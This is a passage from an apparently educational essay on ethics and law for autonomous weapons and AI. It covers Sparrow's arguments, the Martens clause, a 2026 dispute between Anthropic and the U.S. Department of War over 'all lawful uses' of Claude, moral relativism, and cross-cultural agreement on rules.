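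However, a robot may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If these weapons are compatible with respect, autonomous weapons may be too. Sparrow largely concedes this, but he notes that many people are also uneasy about mines. He adds that it is harder to call a machine a mere tool when its advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions.

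Sparrow therefore turns to what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines which acts count as mutilation. Sparrow thinks convention also affects what it means to send a robot to kill, and that widespread public revulsion shows people regard doing so as deeply disrespectful.

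He acknowledges that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons weaker than critics might like. It ties the wrongness of the weapons to what people currently accept, so the weapons could stop being wrong if people got used to them. People's revulsion also depends on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops.

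Sparrow also objects to Arkin's claim that a robot need only do better than soldiers. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. The civilians at risk would presumably still prefer the army that kills two. Sparrow replies that they are choosing between two threats to their lives, so their preference is not real consent. That seems right about consent, but a commander who has to send one force or the other still has a strong reason to choose the one likely to kill fewer people.

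### The law's appeal to conscience

Lawmakers did not claim that their written rules covered everything. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899. Ticehurst, in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997), traces it to a dispute over civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Large military powers wanted to be able to execute them, while smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. The clause covered the gap that this disagreement left in the treaty.

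Under the Martens Clause as worded in Additional Protocol I, which Staiano quotes, principles of international law still protect civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover. These principles come from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS repeated the clause almost word for word.

Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Sparrow, in a post for an ICRC (2017) blog, distinguishes three readings.

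| Reading | Effect of the clause | Consequence for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Confirms that customary law still applies | No new restriction |
| Moderate | Helps lawyers to interpret existing treaties | May support a stricter reading of a rule such as distinction |
| Broad | Makes humanity and public conscience sources of law in their own right | Could make a weapon unlawful without a specific treaty |

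Powerful states have tended to prefer the narrow reading. Human Rights Watch takes the broad one and argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means" of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the judges did not conclude that it banned nuclear weapons in all circumstances, so the opinion gives only limited support to the broad reading.

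Anyone who adopts the broad reading has to find out what the public conscience requires. Sparrow doubts that opinion polls can show this, because nobody has a reliable way to survey the whole world, answers change with the wording, and few people know much about the weapons. Experts know more, but many come from the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to the military. He proposes instead that the public conscience is what emerges from open debate in which people with many perspectives have to give reasons. This is a more attractive standard than a poll, but the debate has no obvious end point, and a court would struggle to say what it had concluded.

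A programmer could not turn any of this into a constraint. If the broad reading is right, a governor containing every written rule might still permit an unlawful attack.

### "All lawful uses"

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government disagreed about whether it was enough to require that an AI model be used lawfully. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's language model Claude "for all lawful uses". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put such a provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

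The company had different reasons for the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government may buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This argument challenges the idea that a lawful use is acceptable. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that current AI is too unreliable, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. This objection casts doubt on Arkin's fourth premise, that a machine can apply the rules, more than on his fifth.

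The Department's case was mostly about who should decide. According to the court's order, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but told its representatives that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. People who think existing surveillance law is bad can still believe that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. That belief is compatible with allowing a company to decline to sell. Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

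When Anthropic refused the Department's terms, the government designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but noted that the Department was free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations, and that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

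On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). These cases concern the government's powers over a supplier, so they will not establish whether every lawful use of AI is morally acceptable.

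### From disagreement to relativism

The parties to the disputes so far assume that a rule can be correct whatever people think of it. Moral relativists deny this. A common argument for relativism runs as follows.

1. Cultures disagree about what is right.
2. If one moral code were correct for everyone, cultures would not disagree so deeply.
3. So no code is correct for everyone, and an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture.
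4. So nobody should impose one culture's rules on another.

The first step is true of many norms, though studies of moral universals suggest that cultures share some very general values. Some disagreements are also about facts. Two families may want the same thing for a grandmother with cancer, but one hides the diagnosis because they believe bad news would hasten her death, and the other tells her because they believe it would not.

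The second step is weaker. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, even though there was a correct answer all along. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a better version of the argument. He thought that scientific disagreements come from poor evidence, while moral disagreements reflect people's ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. His argument is a serious reason to doubt that moral codes track an independent truth. But Mackie concluded that all claims to objective moral truth are false, which is not relativism. His argument gives no reason to think that a culture's approval makes an act right.

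The third step has awkward consequences. A cleaner who protested against the service-lift rule would be wrong by definition as long as most residents supported it. If public support for the ban on torture fell far enough, torture would become right. For a relativist, universal agreement would make a rule right everywhere. That would support premise 5, but the rule would stop being right once enough people changed their minds.

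The fourth step does not follow from the third. "Nobody should impose" is itself a rule for everyone, and a culture that believes in conquest would reject it. Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972), where he called the view possibly the most absurd ever advanced in moral philosophy.

David Wong defends a more moderate relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He holds that several moralities can be adequate, because people can live together well in more than one way, but that some moralities fail to help people do so. On his view, a family in Stockholm and a family in Manila could both be right about how much a daughter should know, while a society that kept slaves would be wrong. A robot maker could accept this view and still keep a few universal prohibitions.

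### The anthropologists change their position

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent it a *Statement on Human Rights*, written mainly by Melville Herskovits. The statement argued that people develop through their cultures, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures, and that science has no method of ranking cultures. Herskovits and the board asked how the declaration could be more than a list of Western European and American values. They had colonialism in mind, since colonial powers had often justified their rule by claiming that their values were superior.

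They were also writing two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany and did not want to tolerate everything. The statement therefore suggested that where a government oppressed or conquered people, its citizens' deeper cultural values could be used to restrain it. The anthropologist Julian Steward objected in 1948 that this exception undermined the rest of the argument. Outsiders who decide which of a culture's values are deeper are already judging that culture.

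The association's members adopted a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* in 1999. In it, the association supported human rights, including a right of people and groups to realise their capacity for culture, and treated the international agreements as a starting point that could be extended. It still considered respect for difference central, but no longer saw it as a reason to reject universal rights. The worry about who writes the rules remains, because even a correct rule may come from people with no authority to impose it.

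### Agreeing without the same reasons

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into its foundations, reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

John Rawls developed a similar idea, which he called an overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In such a consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy, but others have applied the idea across cultures. A Muslim might support the ban on attacking civilians because of Abu Bakr's instructions to his troops, a follower of Kant because each person has dignity, and a utilitarian because the ban reduces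 suffering.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. An army that spares prisoners only because the enemy holds some of its own soldiers may start killing them once it gets its soldiers back, while an army that spares them for moral reasons should continue to do so. An overlapping consensus is therefore more stable, and it gives people a reason to regard the rules as legitimate. It does not show that the rules are correct, and Rawls deliberately left that question to each religion or philosophy.

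The different reasons matter again when someone has to apply the rule. Like the two officers at the bridge, the Kantian and the utilitarian could agree on the proportionality rule and still disagree about the attack. The utilitarian may accept five deaths to prevent 20 elsewhere, while the Kantian may give more weight to what the army itself does to the five.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer starts from particular cultures. He recalls watching marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs with the words "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about how Czechs thought a society should distribute its wealth, but he immediately understood that the marchers wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. He calls this shared minimum "thin" morality. It consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny. "Thick" morality is the detailed set of values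 that people live by, which varies between societies.

A care robot that followed only thin morality would not torture the father, but it would have no guidance on how to answer his daughter. Walzer accepts that this minimum cannot replace a full morality. He also denies that people build the rest of their morality on it, since they grow up with thick moralities and discover the overlap later, often in a crisis. Designers who give robots a few universal prohibitions therefore cannot expect to derive local norms from them, and have to learn those norms separately.

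Others object that an apparent shared minimum may reflect the interests of whoever wrote it. Most of the 26 governments at the Hague conference of 1899 were European. The conference banned bullets that expand inside the body, over British and American opposition. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that colonial troops needed such bullets because "savages" kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit them. The ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, so it did not protect people fighting colonial rule.

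The states that negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s were a much more varied group. Newly independent countries got the Protocol to treat wars against colonial domination as international conflicts, which gave fighters in those wars a better chance of prisoner-of-war status. This arguably made the Protocol more legitimate than earlier treaties, but it also lost the Protocol some acceptance, because it was one of the provisions that led Reagan to reject the treaty.
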